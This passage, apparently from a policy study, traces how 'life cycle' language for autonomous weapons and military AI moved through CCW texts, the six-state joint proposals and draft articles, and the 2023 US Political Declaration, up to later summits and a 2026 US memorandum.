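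*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (1 September 2020) addresses Moyes's subject without mentioning him. Under principle (b), it proposes that designers, developers, officials who authorise acquisition or deployment, commanders and operators should each be responsible for their own decisions governed by IHL. This is more specific than the principle itself, which names nobody. But it would also judge each decision by the information available at the time, and it holds that accidental harm from a malfunction is not a violation of IHL "as such". If the drone hits a weather station after honest testing, a proper legal review and a careful launch, there might be no one in the chain at fault. The state would still be responsible for any wrongful act, but there might not have been one. The American proposals therefore leave much of the gap that worried Moyes.

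The US read principle (c) more broadly than its wording requires. The principle uses the words "may" and "various stages", but American officials saw a need to consider interaction "comprehensively, across the life cycle of the weapon system". The practices they listed under (c) were mostly preparatory and repeated the testing, operator training and clear controls of the 2018 US paper. They put precautions for an actual attack, such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms, under principle (a), which affirms that IHL applies. In this reading, the life cycle mainly organises preparation, while existing law governs the attack. American officials valued the risk assessments in (g) partly because developers could use them to weigh risks against benefits and adjust the design, and the results could help train commanders.

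The UK's view of principle (c) was similar in scope. In a letter to Article 36, the Ministry of Defence (2021) called it "crucial" to assess human-machine interaction "from development right through to end use". It wanted states to exchange good practice "mapped against this lifecycle" as a framework for applying the principles. The ministry was answering a later letter from Article 36, not Moyes's commentary, but it was defending the approach he had criticised. Governments could use a map of good practice to see what others do at each stage, but not to work out how much human judgement a particular attack needs.

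Australia's position in 2020 fitted principle (g) at least as well as (b) or (c). According to Bruun, whose account combines the commentaries with the September meeting, Australia, Finland, Sweden and the US recommended risk assessments, training and more use of legal advisers to deal with unpredictable weapons. Australia, the UK and the US still considered existing law sufficient. In 2019, Australia had joined the US in criticising the term "human control" as open to contradictory interpretations, although Australia also presented a model called a "system of control".

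Kārkliņš found six points of common ground in the contributions, one of which was that the guiding principles apply across a weapon's entire life cycle. This was broader than the 2019 text, in which only principle (b) covers the entire life cycle. Bruun also reports a shared view, from either Kārkliņš's paper or the September meeting, that human control "should be considered broadly throughout the life cycle" because it is a process rather than a single action. Principle (b) also uses the verb "considered", but it refers to responsibility rather than control.

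Many governments were comfortable with that substitution, and Human Rights Watch (2020) told the September meeting that the term "human control" was widely used. The US and the UK, however, preferred "human-machine teaming". Russia submitted a commentary but did not attend the meeting, so Bruun cautioned against assuming that it shared the areas of agreement found there. According to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, there was no report for 2020 because of the pandemic. At the end of that year, human control across the life cycle had wide support but was not in the text that states had agreed.

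## Good practices across the life cycle: the joint texts of six states

In 2021 Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US submitted a joint contribution on possible consensus recommendations, which UNODA lists among that year's documents. South Korea had joined them by March 2022, when the six proposed a set of principles and good practices on LAWS. Their revised version, CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.2, is dated 8 August 2022, ten days after the year's last session ended. It usefully goes further than the guiding principles by listing what people can do at different stages. In March 2023 the sponsors reworked the material into draft articles, which kept most of the practices but dropped the phrase "life cycle" from the main text.

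### Where the 2022 principles use "life cycle"

The August 2022 version of *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, sponsored by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, reprints all eleven guiding principles in its preamble, including their two references to the life cycle. The sponsors also used the phrase in five paragraphs of their own.

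Under paragraph 8(b), one purpose is for states to consider the principles and practices "throughout the life-cycle", for example when they design, develop, deploy and use a weapon. This is the broadest of the five uses because it applies to the whole document, but it calls only for consideration.

In paragraph 22, on accountability, the six added a second point to guiding principle (b) and asked states to consider both across the entire life cycle. The new point is that humans "must at all times remain accountable" for decisions on the use of force. Like (b), it covers only decisions on use. The US did not get everything it wanted, since the joint paper leaves out its 2020 proposals on individual responsibility and accidental harm.

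Paragraph 25 repeats guiding principle (c), and paragraph 26 builds on it with twelve good practices that "can strengthen" compliance with IHL at various stages:

- legal reviews
- rigorous testing in realistic conditions
- physical security and protection against hacking
- interfaces and controls that people can readily understand
- policies, doctrine and procedures
- training for operators and commanders
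- domestic law under which a state can hold its personnel accountable
- rules of engagement that limit a weapon's use
- operations under a responsible command
- reports of incidents that may involve violations
- investigations of those incidents
- measures against unintended engagements

The sponsors called all twelve practices "related to human-machine interaction", which is a very broad use of the term. A military justice law, for example, may make an operator more careful, but it is not itself an interaction between the operator and a drone. The sponsors did not assign any practice to a stage of the life cycle, although the stage is usually obvious.

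The most concrete use is in paragraph 35, on measures "across the life-cycle" against unintended engagements, such as strikes on civilians or on the wrong military target. People can limit the types of target a weapon may engage, and how long, how widely and on what scale it operates, for instance by building in a self-destruct mechanism. They can also reduce automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it) and unintended bias in the AI itself, and otherwise improve control or decisions over the use of force. For a drone that hunts air-defence radars, engineers might restrict the target library and make the drone destroy itself after thirty minutes. Instructors would teach operators to distrust a doubtful match, and the commander would keep the search area small. Unlike a reporting procedure, these measures change what the drone can do in an attack. The six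 states again write only that such measures "can" be taken, and they set no minimum.

The paper uses its strongest language elsewhere. Weapons "must not" be designed to attack civilians, and states "must" review modifications that significantly change a weapon's use and "must" consider the risk of civilian casualties during design, development, testing and deployment. The six states wrote "must" when they named particular stages, and "can" or "should be considered" when they referred to the life cycle as a whole. The pattern probably comes from earlier consensus texts, which supplied most of the sentences and their verbs, rather than from a drafting strategy.

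The sponsors also never applied human *control* to the life cycle. France and Germany had done so in an outline of September 2021. According to *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2022), a comparison for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, the two governments wanted "appropriate or sufficient human control during the whole life cycle". In wording alone, they came closer to life-cycle control than the sponsors, who included Australia.

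### From March to August 2022

Anand and Puscas published their comparison in July 2022, so they were describing the March version. In that version, the sponsors already asked states to consider the principles throughout the life cycle and listed limits on targets, duration and area as measures people could take across it. The life-cycle language therefore predates the summer's revisions.

A drafting error suggests some of what changed. In August the six referred legal reviewers to "paragraph 10 above" for the ban on inherently unlawful weapons, but that ban is in paragraph 16, and paragraph 10 is about artificial intelligence. If the reference was correct in March, the sponsors later inserted six paragraphs ahead of the ban, most likely in the preamble, which has seven numbered paragraphs. The preamble mentions "relevant ethical perspectives" and the importance of continued work. Many delegations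 had complained in March that ethics was missing, so the sponsors may have meant the preamble as a modest concession.

Anand and Puscas also described the March principles as non-binding. The August version doesn't contain that word. In its closing section, the CCW's parties "intend to" implement the practices "as appropriate", which is slightly more formal but no more binding.

In 2019 the expert group agreed that human judgement is "essential" to the lawful use of these weapons. The six states oddly left that sentence out of their August 2022 text, though they used the sentences immediately before and after it. They included only the narrower point that people must make "certain judgements in good faith". Anand and Puscas wrote that the March version described human judgement as essential, so the sponsors may have cut the sentence during the revision, or the summary may have been loose.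 In 2023 the sponsors put the sentence into an annex.

### Whose practices were they?

The sponsors cited sources in brackets for much of their text. They credited seven of the twelve practices in paragraph 26 to earlier expert-group texts. Six of these come from a single sentence in the group's 2019 report, where the group called them ways to reduce risk. The seventh, on security and hacking, comes from guiding principle (f). The sponsors cited no source for the other five, which cover domestic law, responsible command, incident reports, investigations and measures against unintended engagements.

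The six states did not credit Australia in any of the notes, but this proves little, because they did not credit any national paper. They cited only texts that the CCW's parties or the expert group had agreed on, presumably because other delegations would find those hardest to reject.

Some of the joint paper's wording closely follows earlier American text. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States listed "conducting assessments, investigations, or other reviews of incidents involving potential violations" among practices that promote accountability. The joint paper repeats this practice, changing only the last few words to "that may involve violations". The American list also included reporting procedures, a clear chain of command and standards under which personnel "can be held accountable under the State's domestic law". The opening of paragraph 26 also follows a sentence in which the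 US asked the group to elaborate good practices in human-machine interaction "that can strengthen compliance with IHL".

All four practices for legal reviews in paragraph 30 of the paper also have close equivalents in the 2020 commentaries. So does the sentence on state responsibility in paragraph 24, though the US had itself adapted this from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The sponsors considered their practices most relevant when an operator activates a weapon without identifying a specific target, which is the third of three scenarios the US had described in 2019.

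Paragraph 35 seems to have at least two sources. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for limits on types of target and on "the duration, geographical scope and scale of use", in a position reprinted as ICRC (2022). The joint paper lists the same limits in the same order, with an almost identical phrase on duration, scope and scale. But the Red Cross wanted states to regulate through limits, while the six wrote of measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" these things. The self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms match the American list of 2020, which cited a US paper of March 2018, a year before Australia presented its system of control.

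Some of this may have come through the chair's 2021 summary. New Zealand remarked in March 2022 that the six states seemed to have drawn on it extensively. Anand and Puscas found the same three bans on weapon design, such as the ban on designing weapons to attack civilians, in a "roadmap" towards a treaty from ten other states. The chair's summary would explain this overlap, since two rival groups are unlikely to have written the same bans independently in the same month.

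Australia's nine stages overlap with the twelve practices mostly in subject matter:

| Australia's stage, 2019 | Closest practice in paragraph 26 | How close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal and policy framework | Policies and doctrine; domestic law | Partial: the domestic law is for holding personnel accountable |
| Design and development | Security safeguards; understandable interfaces | Same stage, different content |
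| Testing, evaluation and review | Testing; legal reviews | Close, but common to nearly every proposal |
| Acceptance, training and certification | Training | Partial: paragraph 33 deals with certification separately |
| Pre-deployment selection | None | No match |
| Weapon use parameters | Rules of engagement; measures in paragraph 35 | Similar idea, but the wording follows the Red Cross |
| Pre-deployment certification and training | Training | No separate step before a mission |
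| Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Rules of engagement; responsible command | Close in subject |
| After-action evaluation | Incident reports and investigations | Narrower: only possible violations |

The joint paper has no equivalent of pre-deployment selection or a second round of certification before a mission, the two stages of Australia's model that would be the best evidence of Australian influence. It also doesn't use the terms "system of control" or "weapon use parameters", and its practices follow a different order. In Australia's model, investigators pass lessons back to earlier stages after every operation, while the six states asked only for reviews of incidents that may have been unlawful.

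The six states did adopt something like Australia's idea that controls build on one another. Under paragraph 30(d), a legal reviewer advises on practical measures from the list in paragraph 26, so the lawyer who approves the drone could recommend a rule of engagement that keeps it away from airports. This helps with a weakness of the Australian model, which is that people at one stage may never learn of a limit set at the stage before. But this too has an American precedent, because the US had proposed in 2020 that reviewers advise developers on ways to reduce harm to civilians.

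Australia's officials presumably found the joint text compatible with their own system, but its distinctive wording comes from the US, the Red Cross and the expert group. The term "life cycle" alone isn't enough to identify a source, because governments with opposite aims were using it by March 2022. The UK proposed a manual of best practice for each stage of the life cycle, and 23 states that wanted new rules asked for a framework that would govern these weapons "through their entire lifecycle".

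### The draft articles of 2023

A year later the same six governments (Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), whose first revision is dated 13 March 2023. It has seven articles and three annexes. "Life cycle" appears only in the annexes, which reprint the guiding principles and compile the expert group's agreed conclusions.

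Article 1 covers design and development. Weapons "must not" be designed for certain unlawful attacks and "may only be developed" in a way that lets commanders anticipate and control their effects as distinction and proportionality require. Articles 2 to 5 cover use: when a soldier may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions, and how commanders should apply distinction, proportionality and precautions. Article 6 covers accountability.

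The measures from paragraph 35 moved to Article 1(2)(c), with small changes in wording and a larger change in timing:

| Point | Paragraph 35, August 2022 | Article 1(2)(c), March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When people act | "across the life-cycle" | "during development", though the features may concern design or use |
| What they do | Measures "can include" the listed items | Measures "should include" *consideration* of the listed items |
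| Harm to avoid | Unintended engagements, including of the wrong military target | Harm to civilians and civilian objects |
| Targets, duration, area and scale | "control, limit, or otherwise affect" | The same words |
| Bias | One item for operators and AI together | Two separate items |

"Should" is stronger than "can", but developers only have to consider the features. An engineer who considered a thirty-minute flight limit for a drone and decided against it would have followed sub-paragraph (c). The drone's overall design must still meet the main test in Article 1(2), that people can anticipate and control its effects, so the engineer could not reject every limit and leave the drone unpredictable.

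The sponsors moved the commander's part to Article 5, which lists precautions such as changing where or when the weapon operates, warning civilians and monitoring the weapon. Commanders have to assess which of these are feasible. The flight limit in the software and the limit in the commander's orders, which a single paragraph had covered in 2022, fell under different articles in 2023, connected by the law of attack rather than the idea of a life cycle.

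Eleven of the twelve practices from 2022 remain in the articles. Testing, legal review and the measures against unintended harm are in Article 1, and the other eight, from clear interfaces to investigations, are in Article 6. Only the safeguards against hacking and physical interference appear solely in the annexes. The sponsors changed "can" to "should" in all eleven. They therefore made most of the life-cycle approach slightly firmer, although a search for "life cycle" would suggest that they had abandoned it.

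The 2023 articles omit one important duty from the 2022 paper, in which the six wrote that states "must" review a modification that significantly changes a weapon's use. In 2023 that duty appears only in the annex, among the expert group's past conclusions. If engineers rewrote the drone's target library after it struck a weather station, the articles themselves would not require the ministry to repeat the legal review. The articles do not address retirement either, but neither did the 2022 paper.

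The preamble states that the draft is meant to "clarify" what existing IHL requires, but does not explain why "life cycle" disappeared. The change of structure is probably enough to explain it, since the sponsors had less use for a phrase that organises by stage once they had organised their text by legal rule. Much of a weapon's life cycle also takes place in peacetime offices and factories, where legal review is one of the few duties that IHL imposes.

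In Articles 2 to 5, the sponsors again followed the American commentaries of 2020. Article 4 lists five factors for a commander to consider when judging proportionality, all of which were on the American list: the civilians likely to be present, the number of military targets, the weapon's performance, the danger to civilians when it engages those targets, and the effect of any precautions. These provisions would make the drone's commander ask about weather stations before launch, but they don't set an acceptable level of error. Article 3 requires only "adequate reliability". Sanders identified the same gap in military AI policy generally, where governments have principles and engineers have performance metrics, but little specifies which legal standard the metrics should test.

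Eleven practices in the 2023 proposal's articles had already appeared in August 2022, and much of the rest in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* described the proposal as drawing heavily on the political declaration on military AI that the US had released the month before, but given these dates, any influence is more likely to have gone from the Geneva papers to the declaration. In early March, the State Department (2023) told a news outlet that the declaration was "complementary to, but independent of" the work in Geneva.

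### New sponsors

By May 2023 the draft articles had seven sponsors. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten, the original six plus Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Czechia became the eleventh in 2025, according to UNODA. The title of the draft articles has stayed the same. All five newcomers are NATO members in central or eastern Europe, so the proposal gained support among American allies but didn't attract any of the Latin American or African states that were calling for a treaty. The sponsors do not always act together. In 2025 Australia, Canada and the UK also submitted a separate paper with Singapore and six other European states, without the US.

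A later paper by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs takes its description of autonomous weapons from the 2023 draft articles and cites them as its source. The joint texts contain no such acknowledgment of Australia's paper.

### Why not new law?

The sponsors made two arguments, one about what the group could agree on and the other about what the law lacked. Ogasawara (2022) made the first most fully in *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichiro Ogasawara of Japan* on 9 March 2022, proposing to build on eight years of agreed documents "one step at a time". He denied that the joint principles were inconsistent with the position of countries that wanted regulation, and suggested that they would be a useful reference if treaty talks began. According to Stop Killer Robots, the six states argued at a later discussion that only their proposal could achieve consensus. Argentina, Austria, Ireland,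 New Zealand and several others disagreed.

The American argument was more about the law. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) had urged the group to settle the substance before deciding what kind of document to write, under the slogan "form must follow function". In 2018 the US had opposed codifying best practices, but by 2020 it wanted the group to compile good practices. In 2024 it said that states should spell out how IHL applies specifically to LAWS and how they can implement it effectively, and it offered the draft articles as a way to do this. Article 7 fits that view because, under it, the articles neither create a legal obligation nor permit anyone to depart from one.

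Delegations first discussed the principles at a five-day meeting in March 2022. Russia spent two of the days on procedural objections and then allowed only informal talks, without a webcast. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson 2022) therefore relied on second-hand accounts. Several delegations reportedly saw good practices as a reasonable compromise, and Spain suggested including parts of the paper in a future protocol. Many others found the paper far too permissive. New Zealand objected that it seemed to allow weapons that select targets without a human operator, and the sponsors had indeed written their practices with such weapons particularly in mind.

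Palestine objected that states could apply the practices at their own discretion, so rules would differ between countries, and that some of the sponsors were themselves developing the technology. The August revision kept this discretion, since each state would still implement the practices "as appropriate" within its own national system. Stop Killer Robots argued that the paper restated existing law without setting new standards, and that voluntary practices would give autonomous weapons a green light. The first claim is largely correct, and the sponsors would hardly have denied it. The claim about a green light assumes that governments would otherwise hold back, which is doubtful for the states already developing these weapons.

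The argument resumed a year later, when the draft articles were under discussion. Acheson reports in *Taking on the War-Builders* (2023) that Canada replied that guidelines and political commitments don't rule out a treaty, which states could pursue once they had agreed on definitions. Acheson answered that certain states had deliberately drawn out the search for definitions. Canada's point is logically sound, but the sponsors' later conduct gives critics some reason for suspicion. In 2024 Australia still did not support negotiating a legally binding instrument, either in the CCW or in a parallel process, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024).

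Palestine also challenged the claim that existing law is enough. Nearly every delegation considered it important that these weapons be predictable, explainable and traceable, yet IHL contains no such requirements, because its drafters never had to deal with autonomy. The US replied that states should "trust the process", which didn't answer the legal point. The draft articles answer it in part. They require that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, which covers much of what predictability means, but they don't require that a weapon's decisions be explainable or traceable.

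Neither joint text achieved consensus as a whole, but some of their contents did. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*, the group's 2022 report affirmed state responsibility for wrongful acts involving these weapons, in words close to those of the joint paper. The group's report also recorded both binding and non-binding options. That autumn, 70 states went further towards combining the two in their *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which called for rules and measures "such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". The expert group's 2023 report included the limits on targets, duration and area, and the chair later used them in his drafts.

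## Testing and assurance across the life cycle: the 2023 Political Declaration

The six states' draft articles mention the life cycle only in their annexes, but a few weeks earlier the US had used the phrase in the main text of another document. On 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the US State Department unveiled its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The US revised it later that year, and other governments endorsed the revised version in November. Under both versions, states should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI across its "entire" life cycle. Neither version has a comparable sentence about human control over attacks.

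### Ten measures and six promises

The final text, the *Political Declaration* of November 2023, contains ten lettered measures. Under them, states should:

- A: have their militaries adopt and implement the declaration's principles
- B: take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could help protect civilians
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons
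- D: take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias
- E: ensure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care
- F: develop AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit
- G: train the people who use AI or approve its use to make judgements informed by context, and to resist automation bias
- H: give AI systems explicit, well-defined uses and engineer them for those uses
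- I: test and assure systems across their entire life cycles
- J: put safeguards in place against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The endorsing states then make six promises, using "will" where the measures use "should". They will implement the measures, announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about what they have done, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to each other, refine the measures, and promote them to other governments. "Will" is stronger than "should", but treaties normally use "shall". The declaration has no deadline, no common format for reporting and no body to check what states do.

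Steene and Jenks (2023) went through the declaration clause by clause in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both were Pentagon advisers, Steene had worked on the declaration, and they were open about writing to promote it. They stressed that it does not add to or change any state's legal obligations.

### What states should keep testing

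Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of each system, within the uses its developers have defined and over its "entire" life cycle. Assurance is broader than testing and includes all the evidence, from test results to security checks and maintenance records, that gives officials grounds to rely on a system. According to Steene and Jenks, "appropriate" and "rigorous" mean that the standard varies with the consequences of failure, so a system whose failure could kill people needs much more demanding testing than one whose failure would delay a payment.

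For a drone that hunts air-defence radars, test officers would measure recognition errors before the ministry bought it and again after each software update. Security specialists would look for ways an enemy could feed it false signals, and technicians would recheck the sensors after years in storage. These checks would make a strike on a weather station less likely. But a commander could send a thoroughly tested drone over a town full of civilian radars without departing from measure I. Measures B and G deal with that decision but leave the legal standard to IHL.

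The words "within their well-defined uses" limit the testing further. If engineers tested a drone for use in open desert, their results are a poor guide to its performance in a city. Measures H and I make little sense if commanders ignore those limits, but no measure contains an express instruction to stay within them.

The life cycle matters most in the second sentence of measure I, which covers AI that keeps learning or updating after the military has put it into service. Suppose the drone's software learned from the signals it detected on each flight. After a few months it might recognise military radars better but no longer be able to exclude weather radars, and the results of tests done before its purchase would no longer apply. Under the measure, states should ensure that such changes have not degraded "critical safety features", for instance by monitoring the system. Steene and Jenks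 wanted these extra safeguards to be proportionate to the possible consequences of a failure. The declaration does not call for a new legal review when a system changes, although the 2022 joint paper had required one for significant modifications.

The other reference to the life cycle is in the preamble. States should implement all the measures, including training, oversight and legal review, "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", but they can decide which stages are relevant. Only testing and assurance have to cover the "entire" life cycle. Measure C, for example, applies to development and deployment but not to use. The declaration refers repeatedly to development, deployment and use, but never lists all the stages or mentions retirement.

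### Payroll software and missiles

The Declaration applies the life cycle to any "military AI capability", whereas the Geneva texts apply it to weapons. Steene and Jenks included in this term systems that advise commanders, combine intelligence, run payroll and accounts, and help decide whom to recruit or promote. They also explained that the measure on bias refers to *unintended* bias because a military might deliberately favour, say, air-defence officers when it screens candidates for promotion.

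The scope may also be narrower than Geneva's. The measures apply to AI, but a weapon can select and engage targets without AI, for example by exploding when a simple sensor detects a magnetic signal. In practice the gap is probably small, because the declaration describes AI broadly, as machines performing tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Recognising patterns is one of its examples, so the radar-hunting drone would be covered.

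The declaration covers both accounting software and missiles, which helps to explain why its measures are so general. A single rule for both could hardly set how long a weapon may search or over what area. The declaration has no equivalent of the limits on targets, duration and area in the joint texts of the six states.

### From February to November

The State Department's February version had twelve practices, listed in full in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November version has ten measures because the drafters deleted the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the one on further discussions into the promises. They also changed most of the others.

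| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life cycle, in the preamble | Measures "applied across the life cycle" | Measures "implemented at relevant stages throughout the life cycle" |
| Testing and assurance | Across "entire life-cycles" | The same words |
| Self-learning systems | Subject to a monitoring process | Safety features should not have degraded; monitoring is one way to ensure this |
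| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" are part of appropriate care | "Appropriate care" only; judgement remains in the measure on training |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in decisions on their use | Deleted |
| Switching a system off | A required design feature | An example of a safeguard |
| Legal reviews | Among the "effective steps" to ensure that states use AI "only" lawfully | Among the "appropriate steps"; no "only" |
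| Exports | A subject for further discussions | Deleted |
| Automation bias | Absent | Training should reduce it |
| Protection of civilians | Absent | States should consider how AI could improve it |

The revision softened the declaration more than it strengthened it. Leaving out a way to deactivate the drone would have departed from the February text, but under the November text a designer could argue that another safeguard was enough. The preamble's new wording also makes it easier for a government to skip a measure at a given stage. States have more freedom in how they check self-learning systems, but they should now secure a result rather than just run a process.

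The loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is puzzling, because the phrase comes from the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons and the US used it again in its May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. Perhaps some governments that preferred "human control" did not want to endorse the American wording. Steene and Jenks did not explain this or any other change, and commented on the November text as if it were the February one.

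The deletion of the nuclear sentence is easier to explain. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, identified the sentence as the February text's one significant innovation, and noted that the US, the UK and France had already made the same commitment at a nuclear non-proliferation conference in 2022. No other nuclear-armed state endorsed the declaration in November 2023, so deleting the sentence did not release any state from a commitment. But it did remove the text's only reference to "human control".

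### A sentence from the Pentagon

The testing clause dates from February 2020, almost three years before the State Department published it, when the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists them, stating that the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "reliable", the AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses "across their entire life-cycles".

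The declaration divides this sentence between measures H and I, adds "appropriate and rigorous", and changes "will" to "should". It keeps the same list of qualities to test, in the same order. Much of the rest comes from the same source. Measures D, E, F and J all have close equivalents in the five principles. The February version was even closer, as its practice on switching systems off repeated most of the "governable" principle word for word. Steene and Jenks confirmed the source for measure D, on bias. For measure C, on senior oversight, they cited as an example the reviews that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires.

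NATO's AI principles came between the Pentagon's and the declaration. NATO (2021) announced that its defence ministers had agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO later listed the strategy's six principles. One of them, reliability, has nearly the same sentence about testing across the life cycle as the other two texts, but with "robustness" in place of "effectiveness". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* observes that NATO's principles are substantially similar to the Pentagon's, which are twenty months older. The Pentagon's principles are therefore the likely source of both later texts.

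A small change in the November text points to NATO. The Pentagon and the February text called for "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, while the November text calls for "proactive steps", which is NATO's phrase. Either an ally asked for the change or the drafters wanted the declaration to match NATO's text.

The dates and wording strongly suggest that the declaration took its testing sentence from the Pentagon's principles, though it doesn't cite them. Australia's paper of March 2019 appeared eleven months before the Pentagon adopted those principles and could have influenced them. But the Pentagon's advisory board made its recommendations in October 2019 after fifteen months of consultation, which must have begun in the summer of 2018, before Australia's paper. Testing is also only one of nine stages in Australia's system of control, whereas in the Pentagon's sentence it continues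 through all stages, and the declaration uses none of Australia's distinctive terms. Australian officials may have been among the unnamed "allies and partners" whom Steene and Jenks credited with a share in the work, but the testing sentence was the same in November as in February.

The reference to automation bias may be the part of the declaration most likely to have come from Geneva. The six states had included it in their 2022 joint paper, and it was missing from the February text. But the term is common among engineers, so it could have come from elsewhere.

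Explicit attributions of the life-cycle idea are rare, but the UK, one of Australia's closest partners, made one in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It wrote that appropriate human involvement "must be realized at numerous points throughout the system life cycle", and in a footnote it cited British working papers of 2018 and 2020 as the source of this approach. The UK wanted this involvement to result in "meaningful human control", a term the US rejects, although both allies endorsed the same declaration.

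### Who endorsed it, and when

The United States launched the declaration in February 2023 with no other signatories, though accounts often merge its launch with its later endorsement. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reported at the end of October that the US had still announced no endorsers. In The Hague, 57 governments had agreed to a separate "call to action" on responsible military AI, which China supported, although it did not support the declaration. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, gives 9 November as the date of both proposal and enactment, omitting the February version.

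On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The US State Department published the official list on 13 November in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an announcement with the same title as the declaration. It names 45 states besides the US, for a total of 46. Nine days later, Vergun (2023) gave the figure as 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The declaration had 54 endorsers by March 2024 and 56 by October.

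The November list included all six states behind the joint Geneva texts and every NATO member at the time except Norway and Poland, even though Poland had joined the sponsors of the draft articles that May. Most NATO members had accepted a nearly identical testing sentence two years earlier, so measure I required little more of them. The list also included four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco) but no Latin American ones. Russia, India, Israel and China were absent, and China's absence attracted the most attention. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported that analysts thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options.

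When the US published the February text, a Stop Killer Robots official called it "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort to establish a treaty. The US hoped to make non-binding norms the main response to military AI, but the endorsements suggest that other governments did not think they had to choose between such norms and a treaty. Austria, which had proposed treaty negotiations with Brazil and Chile in 2018, endorsed the declaration. So did Malawi, which called in May 2024 for treaty talks to begin "as soon as possible".

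The US State Department hosted the endorsing states' first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the American law firm Akin Gump, records 161 participants from 60 countries. The endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the US as chairs.

### The phrase at the UN and at later summits

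In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced. States again used the phrase "life cycle", this time to affirm that international law applies to the matters it governs throughout all stages of the life cycle of military AI. This affirmation is broader than the declaration's testing clause but requires less of engineers, because states must obey the law at every stage anyway.

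The US launched the declaration at a summit in the REAIM series on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had started. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", quoted in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. According to the blueprint, states should apply military AI responsibly throughout its "entire life cycle" and in compliance with international law. Here the phrase covers responsible use in general, not testing or control specifically. The US endorsed the blueprint and China did not.

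Spain hosted the next summit in February 2026, and this time both the United States and China declined to join the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, Canada and South Korea were among them. The new declaration covered much the same subjects as the Political Declaration. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* mentions risk assessments, robust testing and proper training for operators.

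American policy was only part of the reason for the low number. Several delegates told reporters that tension between the US and its European allies had made governments hesitate to sign joint texts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* adds that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul.

### American policy since January 2025

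The Trump administration appears to have neither withdrawn nor reaffirmed the US endorsement of the declaration. American diplomats have left the declaration out of statements where it would have been obvious to cite it. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee on 27 October, described the country as the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejected global governance of the technology, but did not mention the declaration.

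That autumn the US also voted against a new resolution on AI in the military domain. The United States' *Explanation of vote* credits the country with the first military policy on autonomy in weapons and the first ethical principles for military AI. Those principles are probably the source of the declaration's testing clause, but the statement does not mention the declaration. The administration also welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN". The declaration is that kind of arrangement, so the administration still has room to revive it.

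In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaces a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dismissed as "outdated". The new memorandum mentions neither the declaration nor the life cycle, but it keeps much of what measure I asks for. Agencies must use "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and defence and intelligence officials had to submit standard methods for this within 120 days, including methods for sustaining high-security systems. AI must also be "controllable", which under the memorandum means that people can monitor how a system operates and correct it when necessary. This requirement applies to the system and does not settle who has to judge a particular attack.

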